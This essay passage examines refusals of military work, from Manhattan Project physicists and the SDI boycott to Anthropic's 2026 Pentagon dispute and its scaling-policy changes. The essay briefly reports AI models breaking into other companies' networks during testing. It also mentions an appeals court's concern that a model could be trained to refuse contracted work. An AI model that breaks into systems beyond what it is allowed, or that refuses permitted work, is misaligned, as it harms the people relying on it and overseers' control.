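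After the Korean War began in June 1950, Bethe agreed to consult on the hydrogen bomb project. The Los Alamos National Laboratory quotes him as saying that his "chief desire was to clinch the argument" that the bomb would not work. Proving this would have been better than any treaty, because neither country would need to race for an impossible weapon. But he could not choose what he would find, and proof that one design fails can also point designers toward a better one.

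Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam showed that the original design by Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's chief advocate, would not work. In early 1951, Ulam and Teller found one that did, in which X-rays from an atomic bomb compress the fusion fuel. Bethe assumed the Soviets would discover it too. He became head of a theoretical group at Los Alamos and spent more than a year there between 1951 and 1953. In 1954 he still called the development of the hydrogen bomb "a calamity".

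*In Memoriam* (Garwin and von Hippel, 2005) quotes Hans Bethe's later explanation for working on the hydrogen bomb: "If I didn't work on the bomb, somebody else would." He also thought he might be "a force for disarmament" if he stayed close to Los Alamos. "It seemed quite logical," he said. "But sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist." The second reason has some support, since Bethe later chaired the government panel that designed the first system for verifying a nuclear test ban, which helped lead to the partial ban of 1963. He might have had the same influence without working on the hydrogen bomb, but weapons experience probably made officials more willing to listen to him.

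Historians and participants disagree about whether the refusals slowed the bomb. The director of Los Alamos complained that he could not get the theorists he wanted. The physicist John Wheeler, who moved part of the work to Princeton because people would not come to New Mexico, called the shortage "terrifying". His former student Richard Feynman turned him down. Lewis Strauss, who had served on the Atomic Energy Commission, partly blamed the project's slow progress on its unpopularity among physicists. But Bethe said in 1954, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, that there had been no delay, because in January 1950 there was "really no clear technical program that could be followed". Replacements were clearly scarce, but the project needed an idea most, and nobody knows whether Feynman or anyone else would have had it sooner.

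### The informants who wanted a balance

A few scientists tried to even out the race by helping the side that was behind. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, approached Soviet agents in October 1944 and began giving them information about the bomb. He said decades later that he had acted "to break the American monopoly", fearing that a single country with the bomb could become a menace. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist on the British team, gave the Soviets more information. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he never faced charges, partly because a trial would have revealed that the United States could read Soviet cables.

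The information helped, although historians disagree about how much. Los Alamos describes the first Soviet bomb as basically a copy of the American one, and a common estimate is that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Bethe thought that what Fuchs supplied must have spared them many costly mistakes, but would have been useless to a country, such as Spain, without first-rate scientists and a great industrial effort.

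Hall's best defense is that a monopoly is dangerous whoever holds it. He suggested in old age that without a Soviet bomb the United States might have used its own against China around 1950. Nobody can test that claim, and the Soviet bomb may have made war more likely. Historians still argue about how much it encouraged Stalin to approve North Korea's invasion of the South.

Hall was not neutral in Raz's sense, since he helped only one side. He also made a decision for the whole world at 19, in secret, so nobody could point out his mistakes. He later admitted that he had been "far too sure of myself" and mistaken about the nature of the Soviet state, but he was not ashamed of what he had done. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr and two senior American science officials had similar fears, but they tried to persuade governments to approach the Soviets about international control before the war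 ended. President Roosevelt kept the secret instead, so Hall could reply that honest persuasion had failed, but he had not tried it himself.

The informants also overlooked how the leading country would respond. Truman learned about Fuchs the day after announcing the hydrogen bomb program. According to Galison and Bernstein, fear of what Fuchs had given away helped push Truman, on March 10, to order secret preparations for production before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs had known anything useful about the hydrogen bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Teller later found it ironic that the man who gave away the atomic bomb had helped bring about the hydrogen bomb. York thought that some of Truman's advisers already knew about Fuchs when they recommended the program in January, but Galison and Bernstein find no evidence from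 the time for this.

### The Göttingen eighteen

An individual scientist is usually replaceable, but a country may have only a few dozen people who could lead a bomb program. In April 1957 Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery and wanted them for his army. On April 12, 18 of the country's leading nuclear scientists answered with a declaration from Göttingen. The signatories included Otto Hahn, one of the chemists who had split the uranium nucleus in 1938, Werner Heisenberg, and Max Born, who had also refused any part in the wartime bomb, according to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*. They said that West Germany would protect itself best by giving up nuclear weapons of every kind, and that none of them would help make, test or use any.

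Adenauer replied that such decisions required political knowledge that physicists did not have. He won an absolute majority in that September's election, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads. The United States supplied the warheads and kept custody of them. The declaration still helped start a large protest movement.

West Germany never built its own bomb, but in 1954 it had already promised not to make one on its territory, and its allies had strong reasons to hold it to that promise. The scientists' declaration probably made a secret program harder to staff, but it is difficult to credit it with more. Historians also disagree about the signers' motives. Several, including Heisenberg, had worked on the German uranium program during the war, and some historians think they also hoped to restore their reputation and protect civilian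 nuclear research.

The physicists admitted that mutual fear of hydrogen bombs was helping to keep the peace. A critic could therefore say that they left the objectionable work of building the bombs to American scientists while enjoying the protection. They could reasonably answer that one more nuclear country would have added to the danger without adding much to the deterrent.

### Boycotting Star Wars

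In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars. Two years later, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began asking academics to sign a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. By May 1986 about 6,500 scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the faculty of the country's 20 leading physics departments.

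The scientists who signed the pledge did not expect to deprive the program of labor, since most of the money went to defense contractors and government laboratories. They argued that researchers who accepted the money would lend their universities' names to a dubious program just when its managers needed prestige to win over Congress. The program could replace an engineer more easily than it could replace the support of a respected physics department.

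The evidence that the pledge worked is mixed. SDI's science office still had more university applications than it could fund. Congress regularly gave the program less than Reagan asked for, but it was also worried about the budget deficit, and scientists were attacking the shield on technical grounds. Garwin and von Hippel say that criticism by Bethe and others "contributed significantly" to the loss of support in Congress. Garwin and Gottfried acknowledge that one influential critics' report greatly overestimated how many satellites the shield would need, although its conclusion survived the correction. The pledge may have made the criticism more credible by showing that thousands of experts would give up money over their objections, but nobody has separated the pledge's effect from that of the criticism itself.

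David Parnas, a software engineer, refused for a different reason. He had advised the US Navy for years and did not object to military work in general. In June 1985 he resigned from a Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) panel on computing that paid its members $1,000 a day, and published a set of short essays explaining why. He argued that nobody would ever have good grounds to trust the software, because it would have to work the first time, against an enemy trying to defeat it, and no realistic test was possible beforehand.

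Other scientists told Parnas that the program should continue because its funding would advance computer science, even if the shield never worked. He wrote in 1987 that taking money for a shield he knew to be impossible "seemed like fraud to me". He also held that professionals are responsible for their own actions and cannot leave the decision to anyone else. This is a strong answer to the argument that someone else will do the work. A consultant who takes a fee for a project he thinks is hopeless is deceiving his client, and the fact that another consultant would have done the same does not excuse him.

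Parnas's resignation also put an insider's technical argument before the public, which replacing him could not undo. The panel he left later reported that reliable software was feasible if designers chose a less centralized system. His objection may have influenced that recommendation, but it did not stop the program.

### Can designers know how others will use a weapon?

The Australian philosopher John Forge rejects weapons research, even in a just war. He argues that the basic purpose of a weapon is to harm, even when its owner wants it only to deter or defend, so anyone who designs one needs a justification. Forge concludes that present circumstances, such as an attack by a brutal enemy, never provide one, because a design lasts much longer than the circumstances and its designer cannot know who will use it later, or against whom.

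The atomic bomb fits this argument well. Rotblat and Bethe joined the work to stop Hitler, but the United States used the bomb on Japan, and within five years the Soviet Union had built a copy. Even defensive research can end up serving offensive weapons. Wiener had spent the war researching how to shoot down bombers, and the missile engineer wanted a paper from that research.

But people who refuse cannot foresee every consequence either. If they leave an aggressor with better weapons, the effects may also last for generations. Some outcomes are still more likely than others, and scientists can often judge the next few years better than the next fifty. Suppose a new weapon has a 10 percent chance of being used unjustly in each decade, which comes to about 41 percent over 50 years. That is a serious risk, but it could be worth accepting to stop a conquest that is likely to happen next year.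 Forge's rule would have forbidden scientists to improve anti-aircraft guns while German bombers were attacking London.

If people have a right to defend themselves, someone must be allowed to make the weapons they need. When only a few people have the skill, they may even have a duty to do it. John Wheeler did not want to work on the hydrogen bomb, and asked Niels Bohr for advice in Copenhagen. According to Galison and Bernstein, Bohr asked whether he thought Europe could have stayed out of Soviet hands without the atomic bomb, and Wheeler then left for Los Alamos.

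Bohr's question is a better argument for having some nuclear weapons than for building one a thousand times more powerful. An appeal to defense justifies only what the defense needs, and only while the threat lasts. By that standard, Rotblat was right to join and to leave. Teller wrote in 1950 that scientists' job was only to find out how the laws of nature could serve "the human will", not to decide whether the country should build a hydrogen bomb. That advice is hard to accept because someone has to keep checking whether the threat is real, and voters could not do so because the relevant facts were secret.

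Scientists may also hear about the threat mainly from people who want to build the weapon. In an interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the bomb designer Ted Taylor said that the arms race in his day was driven mainly by "the weaponeers", who were always warning that the other side would get some new device first. Each side can make that argument about the other, and both may sincerely believe they are the defenders.

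Rotblat wrote that he could not promise to behave differently in a similar situation, since he was not an absolute pacifist. Bethe did not regret his wartime work, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Physicist Recalls Scientists' Attitudes About the A-Bomb*. But in 1995, after the Cold War had ended, he called on scientists in every country to stop developing and making nuclear weapons. He said that governments might never agree to stop, but individual scientists could still influence them "by withholding their skills".

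## What happens when an AI company refuses military uses?

An AI company can withhold more than the physicists who boycotted missile defense could, because it controls a finished product as well as its employees' labor. Google left a military project in 2018 after its staff protested. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 was more limited. It wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon but refused to allow two uses of its models, and the Pentagon cut it off.

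### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles in the footage, under a contract initially worth about $9 million. The company said the software only flagged images for people to review, but many employees feared that the military would use those images to choose targets. In spring 2018, nearly 4,000 employees, about 5 percent of the workforce, signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned.

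That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It kept its other military customers and offered to help them with work such as cybersecurity and training.

Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data analytics company that welcomes military work, took over much of it and in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million for the resulting system. Google's departure may have caused some delay, but nobody has shown that it caused much.

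In February 2025, Google dropped its ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance, less than seven years after pledging it. Two of its executives explained the change by saying that democracies should lead the global competition over AI. OpenAI had removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses the year before.

### A willing supplier with two conditions

Anthropic has never tried to stay out of military work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Amodei wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that it got there first by connecting its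 model, Claude, to software from Palantir, which already had approval for classified work.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. According to Lawfare, the conflict began when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth adopted an AI strategy that called for "any lawful use" of the models the military bought. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that by mid-February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing all four companies to accept that standard.

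The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but it would not let a supplier set limits beyond those in the law. On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to agree, or he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk. That label keeps a company's products out of military contractors' work, and the government had previously used it only against foreign firms. Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon* reports that officials also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government.

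The Pentagon's last offer included some of Anthropic's own wording for limits on surveillance and autonomy. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that Anthropic rejected the offer because it did not do enough to stop the department from setting those limits aside. By then the dispute was more about who would make the final decision than about what the military would do.

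Amodei refused on February 26, and Anthropic said it could not accept the demands "in good conscience", according to Semafor's *Anthropic holds firm in DoD face-off over military AI* (2026). The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to switch providers and told military contractors to end all commercial business with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The formal letter, which arrived on March 4, was narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it applied only to customers who used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts.

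The emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, became public on June 30 through one of the resulting lawsuits. Constantin (2026), in *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart*, finds that Amodei wanted throughout to rule out the same two uses and was willing to supply AI for the rest.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company brought two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*).

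On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that an internal Pentagon memo had cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin also saw a contradiction in Hegseth calling the company a threat days after he had proposed forcing it to supply its technology, which implied that national security depended on that technology.

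On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a company willing to train limits into its model might also train the model to refuse work the contract allowed.

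Unlike a shell manufacturer, an AI company may keep some control of its product after delivery. The courts disagreed about how much that control mattered. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems and that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government stopped claiming that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier that disagrees with the Pentagon about limits on use.

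Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work.

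Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government are less hostile. On December 3, Anthropic and five other companies met White House officials to discuss the administration's voluntary AI accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The company says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It still raised $81.3 billion in November, the most any company has raised by listing on a stock exchange. A small firm with mainly defense customers might not have survived the same treatment, so the case is a poor guide to what refusal would cost others.

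### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon had a substitute before Anthropic refused, but it took more than seven months to stop using Claude.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| February 23 | xAI agrees to "all lawful uses" of its model, Grok, on classified systems |
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth order the switch, and OpenAI signs its own classified deal |
| March 17 | The Pentagon's chief AI officer says it will take more than a month to start the transition |
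| May 1 | The Pentagon announces classified deals with seven companies, including Google |
| September 10 | Michael says about 90 percent of the work has moved |
| October 5 | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Claude |

The March estimate comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), and the September estimate comes from Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The Pentagon finished more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline. Claude was hard to remove because it was built into Palantir's Maven system, the successor to the project Google had left. In MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, says the delay shows that such models are "not just plug and play".

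The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's deadline, and the military used Claude in that war for months. Anthropic's refusal therefore never left American forces without a model. If the company had shut off access on February 27, it might have disrupted the opening of the war, and the Pentagon's fear of depending on one supplier would have seemed much more reasonable. The slow transition is evidence of how much harm a sudden withdrawal could have done, rather than how much harm Anthropic's refusal caused.

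Most of the evidence on whether the replacements were as good comes from people with a stake in the answer. Michael told Vincent that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. But Michael has also said that Anthropic's Mythos model has particular abilities in finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. In October, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that excluding such a model could itself damage security, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

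The refusal was unlikely to prevent the two disputed uses. xAI had already signed up, so the Pentagon could get a capable model without Anthropic. Autonomous weapons may not need a chatbot either. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites an August New York Times report on fully autonomous drones already in use, guided by software running on Nvidia chips.

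### What the replacements agreed to

Even if a company's refusal does not stop the work, it may affect the terms on which others do it. OpenAI accepted the wording Anthropic had rejected but says it kept similar limits.

| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI says it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Military use, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | The same, including with personal data bought commercially |
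| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons |
| Other decisions | No further exception | No high-stakes automated decisions |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* also describes technical safeguards. The Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs automated filters and can check for itself whether anyone has crossed its limits. OpenAI does not install the models on devices in the field, which might include weapons. The company announced the clause on commercial data on March 2, three days after signing the agreement.

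It is hard to tell how firm these limits are. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. The Intercept, which sued to obtain more than 400 pages of contract documents, thinks the deal allows whatever the government considers legal. The government blacked out the documents' entire section on oversight of OpenAI's system.

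One document describes special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. Even if that is right, the draft shows that the Pentagon wanted a more compliant model.

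Less is known about the limits that Google and xAI kept. The Intercept found no oversight section in their documents, but the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that one unnamed company in the May deals secured a requirement for human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously.

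Anthropic's stand may have helped OpenAI get better terms, because the Pentagon had just fought publicly over these two uses and needed another supplier quickly. OpenAI's Sam Altman admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed". But OpenAI may have wanted the same limits anyway. The refusal also changed the mix of suppliers, which no longer included the company that had held out for the stricter contract.

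The documents also show that Anthropic had refused very little. In 2025, all four companies agreed to help refine their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems", to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy and to take part in simulated crises. Autonomous systems are not necessarily weapons, so this does not prove that Anthropic broke its own rule. But the military reportedly used Claude to help identify targets in Iran, which is much closer to killing than many people would expect from a company known for its refusal.

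Limits are also less effective if the supplier cannot see how the customer uses its product. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

### The case for supplying

Pentagon officials argue that elected governments should decide which lawful uses of a technology are acceptable. Hegseth wrote that soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Even limits that most people like set a precedent for companies with worse judgment. In 2022, for example, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

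Some critics of military AI share part of this worry. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that decisions about targeting and limits on a state's use of force belong to states, not private corporations. OpenAI takes a middle position. In its July principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it says companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

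Alexander Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska go further in *The Technological Republic* (2025), arguing that engineers have a duty to help defend their country. Government research made Silicon Valley possible, they write, but its engineers now use their talent to build shopping and entertainment apps while the military protects them. They also argue that democracies' rivals will build AI weapons without debating the ethics, so a democracy whose best engineers abstain will lose its ability to deter them. The argument may be right even though Palantir profits when governments believe it and when competitors such as Google withdraw.

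Fear of rivals is a good reason for a democracy to have military AI, but a weaker reason to permit every lawful use. If China deployed reliable autonomous weapons, American forces might need something similar to survive, but mass surveillance of Americans would do little to stop a Chinese missile. Karp and Zamiska's argument therefore counts against a general boycott much more than against Anthropic's first condition.

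### The case for refusing

Amodei objects to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. He said that using today's AI in them would put American soldiers and civilians at risk. This worry was reasonable, and became more so in the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. A developer often knows more than its customers about how its model fails, but the military buys many dangerous things and could accept the risk once it understood it. A developer would also have to give up this objection if its models became more dependable than soldiers.

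The objection to surveillance is about gaps in the law. American agencies can buy personal data that they would need a warrant to collect themselves. Combining such records into a profile of every citizen would once have taken people enormous amounts of time, but AI could do it with little human work. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this. The Pentagon also writes some of the rules itself. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a later defense secretary could change it.

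The Pentagon could answer that Congress should close any gaps. Legislation would be better than contracts, which bind only the companies that sign them and may be secret. But a supplier has to decide what to sell before Congress acts, and it can reasonably ask for a contractual limit in the meantime.

Refusal can also be a matter of conscience. Few people think a print shop must accept every lawful job, and a company's employees may believe it would be wrong for them to build a particular tool. As with George the chemist, this argument is stronger for the employees than for the company.

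The two sides' rights are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. Anthropic may refuse to sell for certain uses, and the Pentagon may buy from someone else, as Lin accepted. A refusal becomes a veto only if there is no other supplier. Claude was close to being the only option early in 2026, when it was well ahead of its rivals on classified networks. Michael now says that relying on a single model was a mistake. Buying from several companies largely solves the problem of private power without punishing anyone.

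In a November interview reported in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael gave the best reason for the Pentagon to do more than switch suppliers. He said that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management, so military contractors who depend on Claude may be unable to do their jobs. Those terms restrict more than the two uses discussed in the emails. If he is right, the Pentagon has a good reason to keep Claude out of that work, but not for Hegseth's first order, which also barred contractors from using Claude for anything else. The 17 former officials warned that such penalties would discourage other developers from adopting safeguards at all.

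### What AI professionals think

The best surveys of AI professionals are older than this dispute. In November 2020, Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of CSET published a survey of 160 people in the American AI industry. Most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and about a quarter were negative. They were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones.

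In the fall of 2019, Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Most opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. Decision-makers at AI companies seem less troubled by military work. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed them for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* and found that they regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer. He concluded that its contract law and purchasing rules were among the biggest obstacles to working with it.

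These results suggest that most AI professionals object to particular uses rather than to the military as a customer, which is roughly Anthropic's position. But the two surveys of professionals were small and took place before chatbots were used on classified networks or to help choose targets in a war. The Maven protest also shows that a company may give in to a small share of its staff if those employees are hard to replace.

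### Can a general-purpose supplier be neutral?

Amodei wanted to help the United States defeat its rivals, so Anthropic was not trying to be neutral between them. Its ban on domestic surveillance was meant to protect Americans from their own government. A company that did want to favor no country would find it difficult, even if it turned down every weapons contract.

Narrow neutrality would require an AI company to treat all sides equally only in goods they want because of the conflict. Google's 2018 pledge was similar in scope, since it covered weapons but not cloud computing or office software. Such a policy works for a company that makes gun sights, but it leaves out most of what an AI company contributes to a war, because sorting through thousands of documents is as useful to an intelligence officer as to an insurer. One American official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription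 at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, which lacked some of the same features.

Comprehensive neutrality would cover those ordinary products too. A company could try offering everyone the same terms, as the United States did with arms in 1914, but export controls and security rules may stop it from selling to one side. It could instead refuse to sell to any armed forces, but they would still benefit from its civilian sales, which can strengthen a country's economy and pay for better models that the country's government may later demand.

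A developer that publishes an open-weight model comes closer to treating all armies equally, because every army can download it. But giving both sides the same model would usually help the side with the weaker models more. The developer would also have no practical way to enforce limits on use.

A more workable standard, suggested earlier for chips and electricity, is to treat rivals equally when supplying goods scarce enough to affect who is likely to win. Claude may have been that scarce in February 2026, when few other frontier models were available on classified networks. By October the Pentagon had several, so one company's ordinary sales made less difference to American military strength. A general-purpose supplier can therefore come closest to neutrality when its customers could easily replace it, but it then also has the least power to stop them from doing what it thinks is wrong.

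## Should a cautious AI developer drop out of the race?

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in two ways, but it has kept building stronger ones. Its leaders warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, yet they compete to build the most capable AI. Critics think a company with those beliefs should leave the race, while Anthropic answers that it makes the race safer by staying in.

### The case for staying

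Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes how it works through hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Rivals can also copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

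The best evidence for this strategy is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic introduced in September 2023 to set out when it would hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. California, New York and the European Union have since started requiring developers to publish such frameworks. Some of this might have happened without Anthropic, and a company gives up much less by writing a framework than by slowing down.

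A frontier developer can also test safety methods on the strongest models and show the public how those models misbehave. Regulators may take a warning more seriously from a company that has seen the danger in its own systems. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, thinks these benefits probably outweigh the harm the company does by speeding up the race. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise do, since some might work for governments or nonprofits.

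None of this obviously requires Anthropic to be first. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer three months behind the leader would have models that handle tasks 56 percent as long as the leader's models can. It could do a good deal of safety research on those models without advancing the frontier. But it would earn less money for that research, and job candidates might be less eager to join.

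### From a promise to pause to version 3

The 2023 policy was a set of if-then commitments of the kind described earlier, with the required safeguards grouped into AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

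Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. Its main argument is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

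Anthropic gives other reasons too. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. By the time longer laboratory studies were finished, stronger models were available. Some safeguards for future models may also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

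These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic could have kept every part of the old policy while continuing to build, but weaker reasons to think that a pause would have made the world less safe. A pause would have done that only if rivals carried on at full speed and the public and governments ignored the warning. A company that stopped training could also still do some research, by studying its existing models and other developers' open-weight ones. Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it was preparing for "has not yet arisen".

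### What Appendix A requires

Anthropic retained some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. They appear in Appendix A of its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
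| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can do so |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

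A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, or is about to, plausibly in part because of automated research. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic suggests these conditions may no longer be remote, although METR measured well-defined tasks and the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

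The appendix leaves out the most likely kind of race. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about to build highly capable models, and one rival has poor safeguards. Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures, so neither of its promises to delay applies. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but does not say which.

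In such a race, Anthropic could justify going ahead with what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its systems add little to the danger other developers' systems already pose. The policy would then require Anthropic to publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, would also have to approve the risk report. When Anthropic doesn't rely on this argument, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve the report themselves.

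Every developer in the race can make the same argument about marginal risk. Suppose four developers are about to build an AI that has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whether one of them builds it or all four do. Each can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, because the other three would go ahead anyway. Yet together they impose a 30 percent risk on everyone. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose serious risks in absolute terms, which would at least prevent it from reporting only its marginal risk.

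### A race to the top is still a race

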